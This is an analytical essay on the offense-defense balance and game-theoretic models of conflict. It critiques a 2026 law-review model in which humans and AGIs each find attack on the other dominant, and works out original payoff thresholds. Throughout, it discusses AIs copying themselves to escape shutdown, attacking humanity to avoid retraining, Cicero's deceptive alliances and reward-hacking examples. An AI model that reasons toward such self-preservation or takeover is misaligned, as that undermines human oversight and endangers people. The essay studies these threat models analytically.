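# Offense-Defense Balance and the Incentive to Strike First in AI Conflict Models

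## The offense-defense balance and the games used to model conflict

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given level of forces or spending. Scholars of international relations use it to explain why some arrangements of weapons and borders make war likely even among governments that would prefer peace. It also appears in game-theoretic models of conflict between humans and AI systems, and between states racing to build advanced AI, where it strongly affects whether the outcome is peace or war.

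In a simple case from nuclear strategy, two countries keep their missiles in unprotected launchers and aim them at each other's. In a crisis, each government has to decide whether to wait. If both wait, nothing happens. If only one waits, the other can destroy most of its missiles before they launch, and with them most of its power to retaliate. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thought the incentive to strike first would be so high here that even states content with the status quo "would be sorely tempted to pre-empt".

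If the missiles are instead in submarines that neither navy can find, firing first no longer protects either side, and waiting becomes the sensible course. The quarrel and the warheads are the same, and only the assumption about what an attack can achieve has changed. A modeler who assumes that attacking works much better than defending has therefore largely committed to the conclusion that both sides should attack, perhaps before specifying what either side wants.

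### Players, moves and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking everything into account, including survival, territory, casualties, and the cost of weapons. In the simplest conflict model, two players each choose to wait or attack without seeing the other's choice. Models customarily treat a whole country as one player, which is a simplification.

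Two players with two moves give four outcomes, and four letters cover a player's payoffs. T is the payoff for attacking a side that does not attack, R for mutual peace, P for mutual attack, and S for being attacked without attacking. (The letters come from temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker's payoff".)

A dominant strategy is a move that gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other player does. Finding one takes two comparisons. If the other side waits, a player gets T by attacking and R by waiting. If the other side attacks, the player gets P by attacking and S by waiting. When T exceeds R, the player has an offensive reason to attack, because it gains by attacking a peaceful neighbor. When P exceeds S, it has a defensive reason, because fighting back late is worse than fighting from the start. A player with both reasons has attack as its dominant strategy.

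A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own move. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is bad for both players. The payoffs in that game are ordered T > R > P > S. In this table and the two that follow, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's payoff is listed first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B attacks |
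|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. Talking beforehand does not help, because each side does better by breaking a promise to wait than by keeping it. Jervis points out that this conclusion holds for a game played once, and that indefinite repetition can make cooperation possible. But repetition helps little if one successful attack would end the series. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, model humans and AIs as the two players in this game.

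In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each side prefers to keep the peace if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. The usual payoff ordering is R > T > P > S.

| Assurance game | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The older name, stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, yet a hunter will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. The game has two equilibria, one in which both players wait and one in which both attack. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

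The two tables differ only in the order of R and T. Being attacked while waiting is equally bad in both. If a modeler ranks an unopposed victory (T) just above peace (R) when the real players would rank it just below, a problem that trust could solve appears as one that it cannot. This ranking is a good first thing to check when judging such a model, because modelers can easily assert it but it is usually hard to establish.

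In Chicken, each side wants to attack a peaceful opponent but would rather yield than fight one that attacks, so the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P.

| Chicken | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, neither move is dominant. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one side attacks and the other gives way. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides randomize and so sometimes end up in the worst outcome. As Jervis notes, a prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken when mutual conflict becomes so destructive that both sides rank it last. Each side then loses its defensive reason to attack but keeps its offensive one, and tries to convince the other that it will not back down. In the remaining case, R exceeds T and S exceeds P, so waiting is dominant and neither side has a reason to attack.

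An offense advantage means that attacking achieves more than defending with the same resources. It raises T, because an unopposed attack is more likely to succeed, and lowers S, because the victim loses more. A large enough rise in T makes it exceed R, and a large enough fall in S puts it below P. The effect on P is less obvious and depends on what the modeler assumes happens when both sides attack.

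The numbers in the tables only rank the outcomes. Ranks are enough to find a dominant strategy, but a player who is unsure what the other will do has to weigh gains and losses by their probability, which requires knowing how large the payoffs are.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's argument

The standard explanation for why governments that want nothing from each other could end up in any of these games except the harmless one is the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. In Jervis's formulation, many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Householders mostly escape this problem, since bars on their windows don't threaten their neighbors, but states often can't. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid the German coast or cut off German trade,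 whatever the Admiralty intended. No higher authority could guarantee to either country that the other would behave peacefully, so each had to plan around what the other was able to do.

Jervis found an example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three outcomes. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line to Seistan, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent money but be no worse off militarily. He concluded in favor of building. He never considered the outcome in which neither country built a railway, which is R in the notation used here. He had worked out only T, S and P, which are not enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game.

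Jervis thought S contributed more to the dilemma than the other three payoffs did. A state that can survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what others do, so its neighbors have less to fear from it. He compared Britain and Austria, which acted differently after the Napoleonic Wars largely because a mistake would have been more dangerous for Austria. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for a troublemaker on the Continent to show its intentions and then stop it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by the time anyone's intentions were clear, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbors' affairs.

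Jervis defines the offense-defense balance by saying that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He splits the idea into two questions, which models of conflict often treat as one.

One question is about spending: does it take more or less than a dollar of defensive forces to offset a dollar that the rival spends on forces able to attack? The answer governs arms races. Suppose that fifty cents is enough, and that each side's purchases worry the other. An extra $100 million from A then draws $50 million from B, which draws $25 million from A, and the series dies away near a total of $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the same opening purchase draws $150 million, then $225 million, and nothing in the arithmetic stops it. (The figures are invented; the pattern of shrinking responses is Jervis's.)

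The other question is whether it is better to attack or defend with existing forces, and whether there is a reason to strike first instead of absorbing the other side's blow. The answer governs what happens in a crisis, when there is no time to buy more forces. The answers to the two questions often go together. If a dollar spent on offense beats a dollar spent on defense and budgets are equal, both sides will tend to build attacking forces and then find it attractive to use them early.

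Offense can have the advantage even when there is no first-strike advantage, meaning the gain from striking first compared with being struck first. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. No affordable defense protects a city against a large missile force, which looks like an overwhelming advantage for offense. Yet if each side's missiles would survive an attack, neither side gains by striking first, because the other would destroy its cities in return. Jervis called this a triumph of deterrence and treated its effects as equivalent to those of a world where defense dominates. A modeler who argues only that attacks are powerful has therefore not yet given either player a reason to strike first.

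Jervis added a second variable, whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Fixed guns and fortresses cannot cross a frontier, so a country that relies on them can be safe without frightening anyone. If it starts to buy heavy tanks and mobile artillery, its neighbors get a warning. Where the distinction is clear, states can also agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Many delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars doubted that the line could be drawn. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis conceded much of this. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive because they are fired at approaching enemy aircraft, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without a screen of them over the battlefield. But Jervis argued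 that some weapons are still clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if others are hard to classify.

The two variables give four situations. When offense has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look alike, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to use them. The unprotected missiles are an example, and Europe before 1914 came close. When defense has the advantage but the forces look alike, the dilemma remains but is milder. Jervis thought this described most of history. When offense has the advantage but the forces are distinguishable, states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still benefit them, and a large enough advantage will tempt even a peaceful state to strike first. The safest situation is when defense has the advantage and the forces are distinguishable, because aggressors reveal themselves and cannot easily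 win.

It can be very hard to establish which of these situations a real pair of rivals is in, and the decision makers may be wrong about it. Jervis argued that Europe in the early 1900s would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned. To predict behavior, a model therefore needs the payoffs that the players believe they face.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

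A preemptive attack is one made in the expectation that the other side will attack very soon. The armies of 1914 are the classic example of the pressure to attack preemptively. Jervis writes that once war seemed likely, both sides believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew that the other believed it. The navies in the same crisis prepared to defend themselves, because submarines, mines and coastal guns clearly prevented one fleet from destroying another in its harbor. The governments and their quarrels were the same on land and at sea, and only the expected result of attacking first differed. The expectation on land proved false once the armies faced trenches and machine guns.

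In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling asked whether two players' fears of attack could feed on each other even if both players were rational and understood their predicament. If so, a small initial chance of attack would grow as each side took account of what the other feared.

A preventive attack is one that a side makes because it expects the other to be stronger later. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to attack with, but the Israeli government justified the strike by saying that Iraq would eventually use the reactor to make them. Bismarck described preventive war as committing suicide from fear of death, though he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment.

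Good evidence that the other side is not about to strike removes the motive for preemption, but it does little to reduce the preventive motive. That motive comes from worry about a future government with greater means, and, as Jervis observes, today's leaders cannot bind their successors. The four-payoff tables represent preemption directly, through the gap between P and S and the chance that the other side attacks. A single-round table doesn't include future changes in the balance of power, so a modeler who wants to represent the preventive motive has to lower R, on the ground that peace now means a weaker position later, or build a game with several periods.

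## A published model of humans and AIs that can attack or ignore each other

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein use a payoff table for a single-round game to predict how people and advanced AI systems would treat each other under present law. They conclude that the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's dominant strategy is to destroy the other or disempower it permanently. To their knowledge, this is the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and artificial general intelligence, which they define as autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The conclusion depends on some version of the assumption that offense has the advantage, which the article covers in only one sentence and a footnote citing Jervis.

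### The players and their moves

Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as the other, a simplification they borrow from models of war between states. They restrict the AI side to systems that have moderate power, reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with human goals.

If the goals did not conflict, neither side would gain by removing the other, but the conflict need not be large. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the owner has a reason to switch the AI off or retrain it, and either would stop the AI from achieving its goals. Salib and Goldstein expect such misalignment because developers shape an AI's goals only indirectly, by rewarding its behavior in training. In one case, an AI rewarded for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game learned to circle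 in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In another, an AI that had learned to collect shields in a world full of monsters kept collecting them in a world without monsters. These cases show that training can miss the intended goal, but not how far an AGI's goals would diverge from ours, which a modeler needs to know to set the payoffs.

Strategic reasoning means anticipating what others will decide and planning around it. An AI without this ability would not foresee that its owner wanted to switch it off, so the owner could do so. An AI with it might first copy itself to computers elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein think current systems already show a good deal of strategic reasoning. One of their examples is Cicero, Meta's AI for the board game Diplomacy, which drew human players into alliances that it then broke.

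Moderately powerful AIs have roughly human-level capabilities, with a wide margin in both directions. Humans can reliably control a weaker AI no matter how much its goals conflict with theirs, so it gains nothing by attacking. A much stronger AI could reliably overpower humanity and would risk little by trying. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of winning a conflict and a real chance of losing, so its best move may depend on what humans do.

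Under current law, an AI is the property of whoever made it, and the owner, backed by courts and police, may copy, retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein call this arrangement the state of nature, because the AI has no legal protection. The company owns all of the AI's working time and everything it earns, so it loses any effort the AI spends on its own goals. From the AI's point of view, computing power used for human goals is likewise wasted.

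Each player chooses between attacking and ignoring the other. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might keep humans from pursuing theirs, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and drones. A player that ignores the other pursues its own projects and does not try to disempower the other player. This is the move called waiting in the earlier tables.

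Salib and Goldstein assume that any attack aims at permanent disempowerment, because a victim of anything less could regroup and retaliate. An AI that killed one chief executive to prevent its own shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger group of people. Humans who disabled an AI only temporarily could expect it to retaliate too. Each side therefore attacks with full force, and the winner takes whatever survives. In a footnote, they concede that someone could dispute this assumption if they doubted that either side could threaten a devastating second strike. An attacker that didn't fear retaliation could choose a more limited attack.

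Under this definition, a company that retrains a faulty model and a coalition of governments that shuts down data centers worldwide make the same move and receive the same payoff. But retraining is cheap and routine, while the payoffs in the model describe a fight for survival. A reader can therefore accept that companies will "attack" misaligned AIs in the ordinary commercial sense without accepting that they will start a war.

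### The payoffs and the case for attacking

Here is the published matrix. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| State of nature | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

T is 5000, R is 3000, P is 1000 and S is 0 for both players. Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the numbers matters, not their exact values. In a later variant they lower T to 3999, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

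To see why attack is dominant, take the AIs' choice first. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring, so attacking gains 2000. If humans attack, the AIs get 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring, so attacking gains 1000. The AIs don't need to know what humans will do. If q is the probability that humans attack, the expected gain from attacking is

1000q + 2000(1 − q) = 2000 − 1000q,

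which is never less than 1000. Even complete confidence that humans will be peaceful does not help, since the gain is then at its largest. Humans face the same numbers and reach the same answer.

Mutual attack is the only equilibrium. When both sides attack, each gets 1000, and a side that switched to ignoring the other would get 0. If both ignore each other, each gets 3000, but either could get 5000 by attacking. If only one side attacks, the other gets 0 and would have done better to attack too. The combined payoff is 2000 when both attack, compared with 6000 when both ignore each other.

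Four assumptions support these payoffs. Each one constrains a different part of the matrix.

| Assumption | Payoffs it constrains | In the published numbers |
|---|---|---|
| An attack can pay, because the winner gets resources that the loser would have used | T compared with R | 5000 > 3000 |
| Attacks destroy some of the value in the world | T + S is less than 2R | 5000 < 6000 |
| Offense has the advantage | S compared with P, or with T | 1000 > 0, or 5000 > 0 |
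| Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack | 2P is less than T + S | 2000 < 5000 |

The two assumptions about destruction imply that peace is better than mutual attack. If 2R is greater than T + S, and T + S is greater than 2P, then R is greater than P. This part of the model is hard to dispute, since few people think a war between humans and AIs would leave both sides better off than peace.

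The assumption that an attack can benefit the attacker needs more support than its wording suggests, because in a prisoner's dilemma the victor must gain more than it loses by attacking, compared with leaving the other side alone. In the published numbers, a successful attack destroys 1000 of the 3000 that the victim would have had, and the attacker adds the remaining 2000 to its own 3000. If the attack destroyed more than 3000, T would fall below R and a peaceful opponent would no longer be worth attacking. Salib and Goldstein list factors that could bring this about, including weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack, but they do not estimate any of them.

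### Two readings of the offense assumption

Salib and Goldstein state the assumption as "it is better to attack than to be attacked and be forced to defend". Being attacked and having to defend yields S, but attacking yields T if the other side does not attack and P if it does. The sentence can therefore mean that T is greater than S or that P is greater than S.

The comparison of T with S is perhaps the more natural reading. It contrasts the winner of a one-sided attack with its victim. In another footnote, the authors say that the state of nature has a strong first-mover advantage, because either side might win if it attacked before the other did, and that is also a comparison of T with S. But the inequality T > S is far too weak to support their result. It holds in this game of chicken:

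| Chicken | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 0, 0 | 5000, 500 |
| AIs ignore | 500, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The numbers in this matrix and the next are invented. The attacker gets 5000 and the victim 500, so attacking is much better than being attacked. As before, a one-sided attack benefits the attacker but destroys value, and mutual attack destroys more. But attack is not dominant, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 500 by ignoring the other and 0 by attacking back. The only change is that mutual attack now leaves each side with less than a victim would keep.

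T > S holds in an assurance game too:

| Assurance game | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 2500, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 2500 | 3000, 3000 |

Here only T differs from the published matrix. Attacking a peaceful opponent leaves the attacker with 2500, far better than the victim's 0 but worse than the 3000 it would get in peace. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. T > S can also hold in the harmless game where ignoring is dominant, for instance with R at 3000, T at 2500, S at 500 and P at 0. Since T > S is consistent with all four games, a modeler cannot use it to identify which one the players are in.

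The published result requires both the defensive reason to attack, P > S, and the offensive reason, T > R. The chicken matrix lacks the defensive reason, and the assurance matrix lacks the offensive one. We can read the offense assumption as implying P > S, but T > R requires the separate claim that attacking yields a better outcome than peace.

P exceeds S only if a side that is being attacked does better by attacking too. An AI that had already spread copies of itself might keep some resources when humans moved against it, while one that had done nothing might lose everything, which would put P above S. But a war that spread engineered diseases and wrecked power grids might leave both sides with less than the loser of a quick, one-sided takeover would keep. The article describes the victim of a successful attack as "permanently disempowered or destroyed", which are very different outcomes.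 If a disempowered humanity lived in reasonable comfort, its S could be well above its payoff from all-out war. Setting S at 0 and P at 1000 rules this out.

The matrix also has no option to defend. Each side either launches an all-out attack or ignores the other, and a side that ignores an attacker gets 0, as if its defenses had achieved nothing. Better defenses would raise S and lower T, and we can calculate how far those payoffs must move before the result changes.

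The authors compare P and S inconsistently. Before presenting the matrix, they write that mutual conflict produces "the worst possible result for everyone involved". But in the matrix, a side that ignores an attacker gets 0, which is worse than the 1000 it would get from mutual attack. If mutual attack were the worst result for each player, P would be below S and the game would be chicken. A few pages later, they correctly call mutual attack the worst global outcome. Its payoffs total 2000, compared with 5000 for a one-sided attack.

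### The authors' defense of the prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could also model the state of nature as an assurance game or as chicken, and that some of their later results are sensitive to the payoffs. They use the prisoner's dilemma because it is a widely applicable model of states of nature, including those between humans, and because it is the hardest of these games to escape, since defection is dominant for both players.

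The appeal to precedent is only moderately persuasive. The authors say, citing Jervis, that classic treatments of great-power conflict look much like their model. But Jervis also used the assurance game and chicken, and much of his argument concerns what moves states from one game to another. Their summary of Jervis includes the condition that offensive and defensive positions look alike, which their four assumptions omit. They assume that offense has the advantage but don't address whether humans and AIs could recognize each other's preparations.

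The argument from difficulty is a good reason to test a proposed remedy on the prisoner's dilemma. A remedy that works even when attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides has passed a demanding test, and the article uses the game this way when it goes on to argue for AI rights. But the argument does not show that humans and AIs are likely to be in that game. The article's abstract says that they "will likely be trapped" in a prisoner's dilemma, and that claim needs evidence about the actual payoffs.

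A footnote adds that the two sides may start with unequal resources. For example, humans' larger initial holdings might lower S, the AIs' payoff when humans attack and the AIs do not. This alone would leave the result unchanged, because the AIs' S would fall further below their P, giving them a stronger reason to fight back.

Inequality could matter more through its effect on T. Suppose that AIs would struggle to run power stations and chip factories without people, so their T is 2000 instead of 5000, and that every other payoff stays as published. The AIs would now prefer peace if humans were peaceful. But humans still do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. The AIs can work this out, so they attack too, because 1000 is better than 0. War remains the only equilibrium, even though only humans want to attack a peaceful opponent. Peace can be an equilibrium only if T is no higher than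 R for each side, so a modeler who shows that AIs depend on people would also need to show that T is no higher than R for humans.

### Objections to two players and one round

An actual AGI would deal first with the company that built it, then perhaps with a government, and these have different interests, so humanity would not act as a single decision maker. Salib and Goldstein partly agree. They say that human decisions about an AI begin with its owner, and that their model mainly concerns decisions below the national level, where ordinary law has force. They add that the company keeps the benefits of shutting down a misaligned AI, while other people bear most of the risk that the AI will retaliate.

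That observation makes it hard to treat humans as one player. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company gains 100 by shutting down and replacing its AI, but runs a 1 percent risk of provoking retaliation that does 50,000 in damage, including 1000 to the company. The expected damage is 10 for the company and 500 for humanity as a whole. The company therefore gains 90 on balance, while humanity, including the company, loses 400, so T is greater than R for the company but less than R for humanity. The matrix cannot show this difference because it has only one human payoff for attacking. Splitting up the human player can make conflict more likely, as it does here, but it also means that a law restraining the company could remove the human side's reason to attack.

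The paper answers part of this by arguing that, because governments would enforce the owner's rights, the AI might have to treat anyone who would side with the company, possibly all of humanity, as its opponent. This explains why an AI could face a united coalition, but not why the coalition would value an attack as the company does.

On the AI side, Salib and Goldstein reply that only one AI actor may matter when the first AGI appears. It could have millions of copies, but they would behave as a single decision maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. The first AGI might also crowd out investment in others. In that case, they say, treating AIs as one player may not be a simplification.

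The point about copies is reasonable if the copies coordinate. The point about investment is weaker, because the article opens with several companies racing to build AGI, and a company that is slightly behind has a strong incentive to finish. A second AGI with different goals would change the payoffs. In the two-player game, the victor controls everything that survives. With three players, an exhausted victor may lose its gains to the one that stayed out of the fight, which lowers T. An AI might also attack earlier because it fears being replaced by a rival. Adding players can therefore make an attack more or less likely, so a modeler has to work out each case.

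The other common complaint is that the game lasts for a single round, whereas humans and AIs would interact for years. The paper argues that this game cannot repeat in the usual way. Once one side attacks, it either wins or loses and the game ends, so a defeated victim cannot punish the attacker in a later round.

An attack ends the game, but if both sides ignore each other today, they face the same choice tomorrow. Whether that matters depends on what the 3000 measures. If it is the value of peace over the whole future, peace is still worth 3000 and attacking 5000, so modeling a single round loses little. If it is the value of one year of peace, two peaceful years are worth 6000, more than the 5000 from an immediate attack. With no known final year, mutual peace could then be an equilibrium.

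However, a modeler who makes this change must treat T the same way. A victor would go on using the resources it seized, so if peace is worth 3000 every year, victory might be worth close to 5000 every year, and attacking would look attractive again. When the paper later adds trade between humans and AIs, the gains from peace accumulate, but a victory is still worth 5000 only once. Measuring every payoff over the same period avoids both mistakes. It still leaves out what the two sides might learn about each other during the peace, and any change in their relative strength.

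## Calculating how strong offense must be before attack becomes the best choice

A table of fixed payoffs reflects only one strength of offense, so a reader cannot tell how much weaker offense could be before the conclusion changed. With a formula, a modeler can vary that strength and find the points at which one game turns into another. The formula below is an original illustration that Salib and Goldstein do not use, but it reproduces their matrix with suitable values.

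### A formula for the four payoffs

Let V be the value of everything the two sides could have between them. In peace, each side gets half. If only one side attacks, the attack destroys D1 and succeeds with probability a. The winner takes whatever survives and the loser gets nothing, so an attacker that fails loses everything to its intended victim. If both sides attack, the fighting destroys D2 and each side wins half the time. Averaging over these chances gives

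T = a(V − D1), S = (1 − a)(V − D1), R = V/2, P = (V − D2)/2.

Offense has the advantage when a is above 0.5, because an attacker is then likelier to win than its victim.

Setting V = 6000, D1 = 1000, D2 = 4000 and a = 1 gives the payoffs in the published matrix. Taken literally, the matrix therefore describes attacks that never fail, although moderately powerful AIs would run a real risk of losing. The payoffs can stay in the same order even with some risk of failure, and varying a while holding V, D1 and D2 fixed shows how much.

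| a | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2750 | 3000 | 1000 | 2250 | Waiting is dominant |
| 0.7 | 3500 | 3000 | 1000 | 1500 | Chicken |
| 0.9 | 4500 | 3000 | 1000 | 500 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 5000 | 3000 | 1000 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma, as published |

Against a peaceful opponent, attacking is better than staying peaceful when 5000a is more than 3000, meaning a is above 0.6. Against an opponent that also attacks, attacking is better when 1000 is more than 5000(1 − a), meaning a is above 0.8. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when a is above 0.8 and chicken when a is between 0.6 and 0.8. Below 0.6, neither side has a reason to attack.

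Offense can thus have the advantage without making attack worthwhile. An attacker with a 59 percent chance of winning is more likely to win than its victim, but it expects 2950 from attacking and 3000 from peace. The threshold is 60 percent rather than 50 because attacks are destructive. If D1 were zero, any advantage would be enough to justify attacking. At D1 = 2000, an attacker needs a 75 percent chance of success.

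The chicken band, from a = 0.6 to a = 0.8, also carries a risk of attack. The game there has an equilibrium in which each side's chance of attacking rises steadily from zero at a = 0.6 to certainty at a = 0.8. At a = 0.7, each side attacks half the time, so both attack in a quarter of cases and at least one attacks in three quarters.

At these levels of damage, the published conclusion holds only if humans and AIs would each have a better than 80 percent chance of defeating the other by attacking first. Both can have that chance at once, as when two countries keep their missiles in unprotected launchers, but this requires much more than offense having the advantage.

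### Why the middle band can be chicken or an assurance game

Now suppose that a one-sided attack destroys more than before and a mutual attack destroys less, with D1 = 2000 and D2 = 2500. R is still 3000, P rises to 1750, T becomes 4000a and S becomes 4000(1 − a). Attacking is now the better choice against an attacker when a exceeds 0.5625, but against a peaceful opponent only when a exceeds 0.75. At a = 0.7, for example, attacking is better against an attacker (P = 1750, S = 1200) but worse against a peaceful opponent (T = 2800, R = 3000).

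The game is therefore an assurance game when a is between 0.5625 and 0.75, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Above 0.75 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and below 0.5625 waiting is the dominant strategy. At a = 0.7, the game is chicken with the first set of damages and an assurance game with the second.

The general thresholds come from the same two comparisons. A side has an offensive reason to attack (T > R) when

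a > V / [2(V − D1)],

and a defensive reason (P > S) when

a > 1 − (V − D2) / [2(V − D1)].

The defensive threshold minus the offensive threshold is (D2 − 2D1) / [2(V − D1)]. If D2 is less than twice D1, the defensive reason to attack appears first as offense grows stronger, and the game in the middle band is an assurance game. If D2 is more than twice D1, the offensive reason appears first, and the game in the middle band is chicken. If D2 is exactly twice D1, there is no middle band, and the game changes directly from one where waiting is dominant to a prisoner's dilemma.

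The rule depends on whether the second attack adds more damage than the first. The second attack might add little if both sides fight to seize the same data centers, but a great deal if each releases a different engineered disease. Salib and Goldstein assume only that mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack (D2 is greater than D1). That is true in both examples, so it does not settle which kind of game lies below the prisoner's dilemma.

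The variant with T = 3999 falls almost exactly on the dividing line. It corresponds to D1 = 2001 and D2 = 4000, which put both thresholds very close to 0.75. Near that point, a small error in estimating *a* would make a game in which neither side wants to attack look like one in which both always do.

If a one-sided attack destroys more than half of V, T is below R at every value of a, so no degree of offense advantage produces a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true if mutual attack destroys everything, because P is then zero and cannot exceed S. Destructiveness and success probability have opposite effects on the incentive to attack, so saying that a weapon "favors offense" is ambiguous unless the modeler specifies which of them it raises. City Journal's *When Do Weapons Make Things Worse?* describes a working paper that makes a similar distinction between a weapon's lethality, which deters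 aggression, and its ability to end a conflict before the opponent can respond, which weakens deterrence.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out draws, truces and limited defeats. It also uses the same damage whoever wins, although a failed attack might do much less harm than a successful one. It doesn't include the order of moves, retaliation after a first strike, or a settlement that both sides might prefer to fighting.

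It also treats the two sides as equally strong. Suppose that, with the first set of damages, a human attack on passive AIs succeeds 90 percent of the time, an AI attack on passive humans succeeds 30 percent of the time, and humans win 80 percent of mutual wars. The AIs then do better by waiting, whether or not humans attack. Humans get 4500 by attacking AIs that wait, compared with 3000 from peace. In the only equilibrium, humans attack and the AIs wait, which cannot be the only equilibrium in any of the symmetric versions.

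The thresholds also depend on attitudes to risk. Because the payoffs are averages, a player values an even chance of 6000 the same as a certain 3000. A player that could be destroyed may not think this way. Suppose it values an amount by its square root, so that each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. In the first example, it would then need a success probability of about 0.77, not 0.6, before it attacked a peaceful opponent. But it would attack an attacker once a passed about 0.68, instead of 0.8, because it now prefers an even chance of a small prize to a slim chance of a large one. The middle band becomes an assurance game although the damage has not changed.

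Finally, the formula assumes that peace requires no spending. Suppose instead that each side must spend 500 on arms to remain safe, and that victory would end the need. R falls to 2500, and the threshold for attacking a peaceful opponent falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Spending on protection therefore increases each side's incentive to attack. If this spending rose above 2000 while the other payoffs stayed the same, both sides would be better off under mutual attack than under peace, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. In practice, the spending needed depends on the strength of offense, so a fuller model has to calculate both together.

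### Letting states choose how much to arm

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe build such a model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They conclude that states are best off when defense is very strong, but that if offense already has the upper hand, making it stronger still can leave them better off. The 2024 revision keeps this claim. It is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when they posted it.

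The calculation starts from the model in James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) of how much two states must arm to deter each other. The states are identical, and each has resources worth 1 per period. Each state spends a share x of its resources on arms and consumes the rest. They also dispute issues worth γ, which they split equally in peace.

If they fight, the loser disappears and gets nothing from then on. The winner keeps its own resources, takes all of γ, and gains the loser's territory, which it values at ℓ, a number between 0 and 1. The winner no longer needs arms, but it bears a cost of war, c, which the model spreads over every later period. The model discounts future periods by a factor δ.

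The balance enters through a number m. An attacker with arms x₁ defeats a defender with arms x₂ with probability

m·x₁ / (m·x₁ + x₂).

When m is 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance of winning, and when m is 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's. If both have the same arms, the attacker wins with probability m/(m + 1), which corresponds to a in the earlier formula. The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 for a therefore match m = 1.5 and m = 4. When both states attack, a coin flip decides which counts as the attacker, so equally armed states each win half the time.

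In the simplest version, arms are fixed and the states choose once whether to attack. Four cases result.

| | Attacking a peaceful state pays | It does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Offense has the advantage (m > 1) | "Offensive War": attack is dominant | "Security Dilemma": an assurance game |
| Defense has the advantage (m < 1) | "Rope-a-Dope": similar to chicken | "Stable Deterrence": waiting is dominant |

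A war costs the same in this model whether one state or both attack. The defensive reason to attack therefore appears as soon as m exceeds 1, and the game between stable deterrence and open war can be an assurance game. The chicken-like case arises differently from the one in the earlier formula. Each state would like the other to attack, so that it can fight from the stronger defensive position, but would sooner attack than go on living with an armed rival. The prize for winning must be large for this to happen. (The name comes from Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman tire himself out against the ropes.)

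In the full version, the states first choose their arms, then see each other's choice and decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they repeat the process in the next period. Peace can last only if each state has enough arms to make an attack on it unprofitable. Bressler and colleagues assume that when peace is possible, the states settle on the lowest arms level that deters attack. If no level deters attack, they go to war at once.

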